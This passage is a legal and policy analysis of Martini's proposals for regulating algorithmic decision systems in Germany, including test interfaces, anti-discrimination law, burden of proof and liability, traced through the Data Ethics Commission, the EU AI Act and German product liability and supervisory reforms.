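Because logs only record the past, Martini would also require operators to maintain a technical interface through which supervisors can test the running system at any time. An authority could submit two fictitious employees who differ only in their hours and compare their ratings. It would also have the right to see the source code, the learning mechanisms, the underlying data and the results. Martini considers such access particularly important for credit bureaus, because outsiders can hardly prove that a score formula disadvantages a group. OpenSCHUFA, a large campaign that collected volunteers' data to examine SCHUFA's scoring, soon reached its limits because it had too little data from too narrow a range of people.

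Martini thinks the operator's trade secrets would be safe, because the authority must keep them confidential and courts could use an *in camera* procedure, in which judges examine secret material without passing it to the other side. But under the administrative court rule he cites as a model, a special panel of judges reads the withheld files only to decide whether they may stay secret. If they may, the court that hears the case normally has to rule without them. An employee suing over her rating would need that court to read the files, and she would then have to accept that she could not see or answer part of the evidence.

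Martini would not give consumer associations access to the interface, although he finds the idea attractive at first sight. He argues that deep tests could expose a company's most valuable secrets and, in extreme cases, disrupt the system. He also notes that a single odd result may not indicate a real error, and that agreed standards for testing do not yet exist. These last two objections apply equally to tests by an authority, so the argument for excluding consumer associations depends mainly on protecting secrets.

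Instead, authorised associations could force the authority to run a test. Martini compares this to the procedure by which victims of crime can compel a prosecution in Germany. The association would have to present signs of an unlawful practice and show that it could not otherwise make proper use of its right to sue. The problem is that it would need evidence to obtain the test that is supposed to produce the evidence. Employees of one company could perhaps find enough by comparing their ratings. The experience of OpenSCHUFA suggests that borrowers would find it much harder, so the usefulness of the procedure depends heavily on how little the law accepts as a sign of an unlawful practice.

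### Extending the AGG

The AGG covers work, so it already applies to the staff rating system. For other areas of life, Martini considers adding a ninth entry to the list in section 2 of the AGG. It would cover unequal treatment between private parties that results from algorithm-based data analysis or an automated decision procedure. Germany could do this on its own, because the EU directives in this field leave room for national rules and the EU's power over data protection covers the processing more than the content of the decision.

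By 2019 Martini had become more cautious. In the opinion, he recalls the "AGG hoppers", people who apply for jobs they do not want to claim compensation for the rejection. He therefore offers a narrower alternative, which would add only particular fields, such as consumer contracts that depend on scoring, or particular techniques, such as facial recognition.

The hoppers made their claims in recruitment, which the statute has always covered, so their history is weak evidence about lending or insurance. But online applications take only minutes and someone could send hundreds, so the worry has some basis. A bigger objection to the general clause is that it would treat identical refusals differently. A small landlord who ranks tenants by age with an app might break the law, while a neighbour who does the same by instinct would not. The clause would also extend the statute to new areas of life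 without adding protected grounds. A borrower's address would still not be a protected ground, and a shop could still charge more to people willing to pay more.

### Why Martini does not want an algorithm authority

Many bodies supervise software in Germany, including the Federal Cartel Office, the state media authorities, the financial supervisor BaFin, the Federal Anti-Discrimination Agency and the data protection authorities. Martini rejects the idea of a single authority, although he sees the appeal of gathering scarce technical experts in one place.

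A new authority for algorithms would need expertise in data protection, anti-discrimination and competition law, because algorithms touch many fields of law. Data protection authorities know little about the AGG, and the Anti-Discrimination Agency lacks deep knowledge of data protection. The constitution is another obstacle, because the federal states generally carry out federal laws, and the federal government has no power to carry out the states' own laws. EU law also guarantees independent data protection authorities, so Germany could not simply transfer their tasks to a new body.

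The constitutional argument is weaker than it looks for the companies at the centre of the book. Martini himself notes in a footnote that the federal government could assign data protection supervision of private companies to the Federal Commissioner for Data Protection. The need for specialists does not rule out a single authority either, since it could have specialised departments. The main remaining argument is the guarantee in EU law, which protects data protection authorities but does not prevent a new body from taking on other tasks.

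Martini instead proposes a federal support unit that would have technical staff but could not give orders to companies. It would develop test methods, turn legal requirements into technical standards and lend teams of examiners to the existing authorities, which would act on the findings. He compares it to the national metrology institute and the Federal Office for Information Security, and thinks Germany could set it up without a change to the GDPR. He recommends private bodies only for limited tasks such as certification. He also considers a private company modelled on IQWiG, the institute that evaluates the benefits of medicines for the German health system, but IQWiG mostly works with published studies, whereas an algorithm examiner would handle trade secrets.

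A support unit solves the shortage of experts but doesn't give the agencies it advises any new powers. The Anti-Discrimination Agency is the obvious body to deal with the staff rating system, but its role is to advise and mediate, and it can't order an employer to change the software. A data protection authority might intervene if it regarded the ratings as unfair processing. Otherwise, the employees would have to go to court.

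### What each side would have to prove

Claimants usually have to prove what the other side did wrong and that this caused their loss, which is very difficult if they can't look inside the software. Martini compares them to patients and buyers of defective products, for whom German law already eases the burden of proof in certain cases. He proposes a graded system in which the claimant would only have to present facts that make it more likely than not that the software used an impermissible criterion. The operator could then defend itself with its logs, proof that it supervised the system adequately, or other evidence that undermines the presumption. According to the 2017 article, the operator may have to either disclose a good deal about the system's internal workings, including parts of the code *in camera*, or accept liability.

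Suppose a woman who works part-time and was rated "good" sues for the bonus. She could present the invented figures above, ideally from an official test, together with the rerun without hours. The company could answer that the version that rated her ignored hours and that the test was run on a different one, but it would need logs to prove this. Or it could admit the criterion and try to justify it, for instance by arguing that people who work more contribute more. It would then have to explain why it needs to count hours instead of measuring results. Proof of careful supervision would not help much, since the rating disadvantages women even if the company supervised it closely. That defence better suits a negligence claim, such as one over an accident with a machine.

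The group figures also do not show that this woman would have received the bonus, because only 23% of women would get the top rating even without the hours criterion. The company could rerun her file without that criterion, and if she were still rated "good", her claim to the bonus would be weak even though the system discriminates. Nobody could do this calculation without a record of her data and the software version, so the logs may matter more than the rule on the burden of proof.

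Much of the graded burden of proof already exists in employment law. Section 22 of the AGG shifts the burden of proof once a claimant has proved signs of discrimination. The Part-Time and Fixed-Term Employment Act forbids employers to treat part-time staff worse without an objective reason, whatever their sex. The main thing employees lack today is access to the evidence. A graded burden of proof would add more in fields without such rules.

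For a few systems, Martini would drop the requirement of fault. German law already imposes strict liability for vehicles, medicines and the keeping of certain animals. He argues that software in general is not comparably dangerous, but that care robots and some medical applications can injure or kill. In his view, whoever profits from such a system should pay for its errors, even if nobody could have foreseen its behaviour. In the article, he also proposes compulsory insurance, so that injured people can be compensated even if the company has no money. Strict liability would not apply to staff ratings. In the opinion's overview, it covers only medical applications, care robots and self-driving cars.

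### Competitors, associations and judgments with wider effect

Many people will not sue over a modest loss, even when the total harm is large, so Martini wants others to enforce the law as well. Competitors could send a formal warning to a company whose software discriminates or otherwise violates personality rights, demanding that it stop. They have an economic reason to watch each other and often understand the technology. Because law firms in Germany have a history of sending such warnings mainly to collect fees, Martini would cap the recoverable costs at fixed amounts. Warnings are better suited to software that customers encounter, such as a price calculator, than to software that rates a company's own staff, which a rival is unlikely to know or care about.

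Consumer associations could sue over unlawful algorithm-based decisions without waiting for a particular victim. Only vetted, registered and non-profit associations would have this right, again to prevent abuse. A state-supported arbitration body could settle smaller disputes more cheaply. Consumer associations are the wrong claimants for the staff rating system, but the AGG already lets works councils and trade unions go to court over an employer's gross violations.

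An individual victory is also limited because a civil judgment normally binds only the two parties. If the part-time employee won, the company could pay her and keep using the software for everyone else. In the article, Martini suggests extending the effect of such judgments, letting the court prohibit the practice altogether, or letting an association join the case and apply for the prohibition. He sees a difficulty in the principle that civil courts decide on the facts the parties present. A badly argued case could then produce a poor rule for many people who had no part in it. Letting an association join seems the safest option, since the association would argue for the whole group.

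The German legislature is largely free to make these changes to liability and court procedure, whereas it has less freedom to impose most of the duties on operators. Germany could therefore have adopted these changes before the rest of the programme.

### A code of conduct "with teeth"

Martini also wants to draw on the industry's own knowledge at every stage, because operators understand their systems better than any authority and may accept rules more readily if they helped to write them. Critics usually object that voluntary codes only give the appearance of regulation, and Martini largely agrees. He cites the European Commission's failed attempts to get Facebook to deal properly with defamation and racist posts through self-regulation. The opinion adds that codes are often vague, carry no penalties and mostly repeat the law. To support his doubt that such codes have much effect, it also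 refers to a 2018 study by Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill on whether a professional code changes software developers' ethical decisions.

Martini proposes an "Algorithmic Responsibility Codex" backed by a legal duty. The model is section 161 of the Stock Corporation Act, which requires listed companies to declare every year whether they follow the recommendations of the German Corporate Governance Code and to give reasons where they do not ("comply or explain"). A commission with members from consumer associations, civil society, software companies, public administration and research would write the codex's recommendations. Providers of rights-sensitive software would publish a similar declaration on their websites every year, and an authority could fine them if it were false.

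A company can be fined for a false declaration, but not for departing from the code. Our invented company could meet its duty by truthfully writing that it does not test its ratings for indirect discrimination because testing is too expensive. Martini relies on damage to a company's reputation to discourage such departures. That may work for listed companies, whose investors can read the declaration and sell their shares, although he acknowledges that the existing code has its critics. An employee or a borrower has far fewer ways to react. The declaration could still be useful in court, where a company that had publicly declined to test its system would have trouble claiming to have supervised it well.

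Martini has similar hopes for audits by private bodies, provided that they continue throughout the life of a system, because a single certificate before use would have the same weakness as a single approval. Germany could not introduce either the code or the audit scheme alone, because the GDPR specifies which forms of self-regulation member states may use, and "comply or explain" is not among them.

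## Reviews, citations and later legislation

When Martini finished the book in 2019, the EU had no statute specifically for AI. It now has one, along with new liability rules for software, so most of his proposals have a counterpart in later policy. Reactions to the book are harder to trace.

### Reviews and early responses

Jochen Zenthöfer reviewed *Blackbox Algorithmus* for the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* together with *Hello World*, a popular book about algorithms by the British mathematician Hannah Fry. The review takes its stories from Fry, including one about an American judge who ignored a lenient sentence agreed on by prosecution and defence and followed a program that recommended a longer prison term. The program counted the 19-year-old defendant's youth against him and would have recommended no prison if he had been 36. Zenthöfer draws on Martini to discuss how the law should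 deal with such software.

He finds that Martini makes "many good proposals". He picks out the testing foundation, the data protection traffic light, the risk classes modelled on medical device law, and the mix of preventive duties, continuing checks, liability and regulated self-regulation. He also reports, without objecting, Martini's view that a general duty to publish source code would not help and that the legislature should not regulate too strictly.

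Zenthöfer reviews the book favourably for general readers but doesn't examine whether the tools would work. He is too sweeping when he reports that all of this can only happen at the European level, because Martini's opinion leaves Germany considerable freedom over liability and court procedure.

Reviews in the specialist law journals are difficult to find, though this may reflect access more than neglect, since most of these journals keep their review pages behind paywalls. The monograph's influence is also hard to separate from that of Martini's other texts, because he published the same core ideas in the 2017 article, the opinion and an English book chapter. *Martin Ebers and Susana Navas (eds) Algorithms and Law*, de Elizalde's review of the volume that contains the English chapter, summarises the chapter in a sentence as dealing with opacity, discrimination and the monopolisation of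 market power and knowledge, with proposals for legislation. The review takes no position on the chapter.

Two more substantial responses predate the book and concern the 2017 article. In a 2018 report on algorithmic accountability, Christoph Busch, a law professor in Osnabrück, agreed with Martini about labels and control algorithms. Busch may not have taken the idea of control algorithms from Martini, because he also discusses the European data protection authorities' guidelines on profiling, which had already recommended "algorithmic auditing" in October 2017.

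Erich Schweighofer, Christoph Sorge and their co-authors questioned what a label should say. This is a serious problem for Martini's broadest labelling duty, because the statement "This service uses an algorithm" is true of nearly every website.

In his report, Busch also draws on Martini's work on Article 22 GDPR, which is separate from the book. He adopts Martini's narrow reading of the right to human intervention, under which a person can demand it only for legitimate reasons in the individual case. He also agrees with Martini that a menu of prewritten statements does not give people a real chance to present their point of view.

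Busch shares Martini's doubt that the credit scoring rules in section 31 of the Federal Data Protection Act are compatible with EU law. He argues that the GDPR lets member states create exceptions for automated decisions, but section 31 also regulates scores that only prepare a human decision. The SCHUFA judgment of 2023 has since weakened this argument, because a score can now count as an automated decision itself. The argument still applies to scores that have much less influence on the final decision.

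German scholarship on the subject has since become more specialised. Schäufler's monograph *Regulierung von Systemen Künstlicher Intelligenz durch die DSGVO* is devoted to regulating AI through the GDPR, which was one part of Martini's much larger programme.

### The Data Ethics Commission

The Data Ethics Commission, of which Martini was a member, presented its report in October 2019. Its best-known idea is a pyramid with five levels of risk. Harmless applications at the bottom need no special rules. At the second level, operators would, for instance, have to be transparent and publish a risk assessment. The third level could add approval before use, and the fourth could add a live interface for an authority to supervise the system continuously. At the top level, the commission recommends a complete or partial ban.

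The pyramid clearly resembles Martini's risk classes, but they are not its only possible source. In a study for vzbv published in January 2019, the computer scientists Tobias Krafft and Katharina Zweig had proposed five classes, ranging from no regulation to a class in which nobody should use learning systems. The pyramid is closer to this scheme than to Martini's division into high, considerable and low sensitivity, which has no level for bans.

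Some of the commission's less famous recommendations look much more like Martini's. It suggests an "Algorithmic Accountability Codex" modelled on the Corporate Governance Code, with a duty to comply or explain, and a federal competence centre to support the existing authorities with technical expertise. It also considers extending the AGG to discrimination that results from automated data analysis or automated decision procedures, in almost the same words as Martini's ninth entry for section 2. He probably brought these ideas into the discussions, but the report is the joint work of sixteen people and does not attribute its recommendations to individual members.

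The European Commission's February 2020 white paper on AI mentions the German Data Ethics Commission's proposal for five levels of regulation, from none for the most innocuous systems to a complete ban for the most dangerous. The officials preparing the AI Act therefore knew of the proposal, but this does not show that they based the Act's structure on it. The white paper itself favoured a simpler division between high-risk AI and everything else.

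Martini continued to work on particular applications in *Automatisch erlaubt*, a 2020 Bertelsmann Stiftung study he wrote with colleagues. It examines five uses of algorithmic systems, beginning with university admissions and whether France's system could serve as a model.

### The AI Act

The AI Act became law in 2024. It bans a few practices, such as most systems that infer employees' emotions at work, and places heavy duties on "high-risk" systems. Some other systems, such as chatbots, only have to meet transparency rules, and most software has no new duties.

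Martini combined case-by-case risk assessment with lists of typical applications, while the EU's AI Act relies mainly on lists. One annex lists high-risk purposes, including credit scoring, the selection and evaluation of employees, access to public benefits, and the pricing of life and health insurance. The European Commission can amend this list under conditions set out in the Act, much as the German government updates its annexes on waste water. Another annex covers AI used as a safety component in regulated products such as machinery and medical devices, which would include some care robots.

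Software that merely prepares a human decision can also be high-risk. A listed system is exempt from this classification if it does not materially influence the outcome, unless it profiles people. As Martini wanted, the Act thus covers much of the software that falls outside Article 22 GDPR.

The list is shorter than Martini's, however. It omits personalised prices, film suggestions, review sites and most smart-home devices. A separate law, the Digital Services Act of 2022, covers news feeds and requires platforms to state the main parameters of their recommendations. Martini wanted to treat so many sectors strictly that a narrower selection may be an improvement, but the omission of personalised pricing is debatable because he considered it sensitive enough to warrant individual explanations.

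The AI Act also has a narrower scope than Martini's book, which started from any computer algorithm. The Act covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and its recitals exclude software that only executes rules written by people. A short scoring formula drawn up by hand may therefore fall outside the Act, however much it matters to a borrower, but the GDPR still applies to it.

The next table compares the duties Martini proposes with the Act's duties for high-risk systems. Under the Act, a "provider" develops a system or sells it under its own name, and a "deployer" is roughly what Martini calls the operator.

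| Martini's proposal | Counterpart in the AI Act | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people that software is assessing them | Deployers must inform people when a listed system makes or assists decisions about them (Article 26) | Covers far fewer applications |
| Give reasons for individual decisions | Right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision (Article 86) | People have to ask |
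| Publish a broad impact assessment | Assessment of effects on fundamental rights (Article 27) | Mainly for public bodies, providers of public services, lenders and certain insurers; the results go to an authority |
| Manage risks throughout use | Risk management system (Article 9) | The duty falls on the provider |
| Keep logs | Automatic logging, with logs kept for at least six months (Articles 12, 19 and 26) | No hardship clause of the kind Martini suggests |
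| Give supervisors a technical interface | Access to documentation and data, where appropriate through an interface (Article 74) | Source code only if other tests are not enough |
| State approval for a few dangerous systems | Conformity assessment (Article 43) | Providers of most listed systems assess themselves |

The shift from operator to provider makes sense for many duties, because an employer who buys a rating program can't redesign it. But the same program may be harmless in one company and discriminatory in another that uses different data. The Act partly addresses this by requiring deployers to monitor the system and, where they control the input data, to ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative.

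The hypothetical company's software, which rewards long hours, would count as high-risk because it evaluates employees. The provider would have to examine the training data for bias that could lead to illegal discrimination, and the employer would have to tell staff before introducing the software. Someone would then have a good chance of noticing that women receive fewer top ratings. Employment law and the AGG would still determine whether the employer may reward long hours despite this disparity.

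Most of this does not apply yet. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them by amending the AI Act in its Digital Omnibus. Politikexpress' *KI-Verordnung* (2026) distinguishes the rules that have applied since 2 August from those the amendment postponed. The high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including credit and employment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The right to an explanation is not in the postponed chapter, but the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are, so it is doubtful whether a rejected borrower can already rely on this right.

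Even after those dates, private operators can generally keep using systems that were on the market beforehand without meeting the high-risk duties, unless the design changes significantly. An old rating program could stay exempt for years. Exempting systems based on when they were introduced fits poorly with Martini's idea of continuing duties. It saves companies the cost of rebuilding their documentation, but the oldest systems may be the ones that nobody ever examined for discrimination.

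In 2024 Martini and Christiane Wendehorst, who had co-chaired the Data Ethics Commission, published a commentary that explains the Act article by article. His work on it shows that he is still involved in the debate, but does not imply that he approves of every provision.

### Liability for software

On liability, legislators have moved closest to Martini's position in cases of physical harm. The EU's Product Liability Directive of 2024 makes manufacturers liable for defective software even if they were not at fault. Germany had to adapt its law by 9 December 2026. The federal government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Bundesregierung 2026), describes the change as the first comprehensive reform of German product liability since 1989. *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Hausding 2026) gives 8 October 2026 as the date of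 the Bundestag vote.

The Bundestag passed the new product liability law, which takes effect on 9 December. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, explains that the law covers apps, cloud services and AI systems however they are delivered, and that it takes account of a manufacturer's ability to fix faults through updates. It also protects privately used data. Open-source software is exempt if it is developed or provided outside a business activity.

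The directive's rules on evidence resemble Martini's graded burden of proof. If a care robot drops a patient, for example, she first has to present enough facts to make her claim plausible. The court can then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as the robot's logs, while protecting trade secrets. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the robot was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or link is likely.

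Unlike the directive, Martini's strict liability would not require a defect. It would also cover even unforeseeable behaviour, whereas under the directive a manufacturer can normally escape liability if the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The directive also has no equivalent to his compulsory insurance.

German industry objected particularly to the disclosure rules. According to heise online's *Update for liability law*, the industry associations ZVEI and VDMA feared that the rules could expose source code and design data. The chambers of commerce and the German Bar Association criticised what they saw as a de facto reversal of the burden of proof for complex products. Martini's proposals would probably draw the same objections.

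The reform does little for people harmed by an unfair score. Product liability covers injury, property damage and loss of data. Under the directive's recitals, discrimination, privacy violations and purely economic loss do not by themselves trigger liability. A woman who loses her bonus because of biased software cannot claim under these rules, and neither can a borrower who pays too much interest.

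A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have come closer to helping them by letting courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI and, under certain conditions, presume that an operator's or provider's fault had caused the system's output. The European Commission gave discrimination in recruitment as an example of a claim that would become easier. In its work programme for 2025, it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. Injured patients therefore have new rules on proof, while most people whom software has merely judged badly depend on the older law, including the AGG where it applies.

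### The unfinished reform of equal treatment law

Germany could have helped those people by amending its General Equal Treatment Act (AGG), without waiting for EU legislation. The government that took office in 2021 promised to close gaps in the act, but its term ended in 2025 without a reform.

In a 2023 opinion for the Federal Anti-Discrimination Agency, the lawyers Indra Spiecker genannt Döhmann and Emanuel Towfigh recommended that the AGG expressly cover discrimination through automated decision systems. They also wanted operators to disclose information about how their systems work, and an arbitration body for disputes. These proposals overlap a good deal with Martini's programme, but clarifying that an employer is responsible for a program's decisions helps in fields that the AGG already covers, while Martini's ninth entry would extend the law to new ones.

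### Germany's choice of supervisor

Martini had argued against a single authority for algorithms and for a federal unit that would lend experts to existing authorities. Germany combined the two approaches in KI-MIG, its law implementing the AI Act, which came into force on 29 July 2026, almost a year after the EU's deadline for naming supervisors. Schäfer reports in *Bundesnetzagentur* that the law gives the central role to the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator for networks such as electricity and telecommunications, which is also supposed to promote AI innovation.

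The agency is more powerful than Martini's support unit, but it does not replace the other authorities. BaFin remains important for financial firms, and the government's bill provided for a competence centre at the Bundesnetzagentur to help other supervisors with technical questions. The centre is the closest match to his plan. The combination of central and specialised authorities suggests that he overstated the need to choose between them.

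*KI-Aufsicht für Unternehmen*, from the consultancy blog Dr. Datenschutz, argues that the data protection authorities will usually matter more to firms that use AI than the new supervisor will, despite its central role. This is plausible, at least for now, because the GDPR already applies whenever an employer or lender feeds personal data into a program, whereas the main high-risk duties will not start until December 2027.

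The AI Act could also remedy the Anti-Discrimination Agency's weakness, which Martini's plan would have left in place. Article 77 lets public bodies that protect fundamental rights obtain a system's documentation. If the documents do not show whether there has been a violation, such a body can ask the market supervisor to organise a technical test. An equality body with these powers could have the staff rating software examined without employing its own programmers, although it would still need a reason to suspect that particular program.
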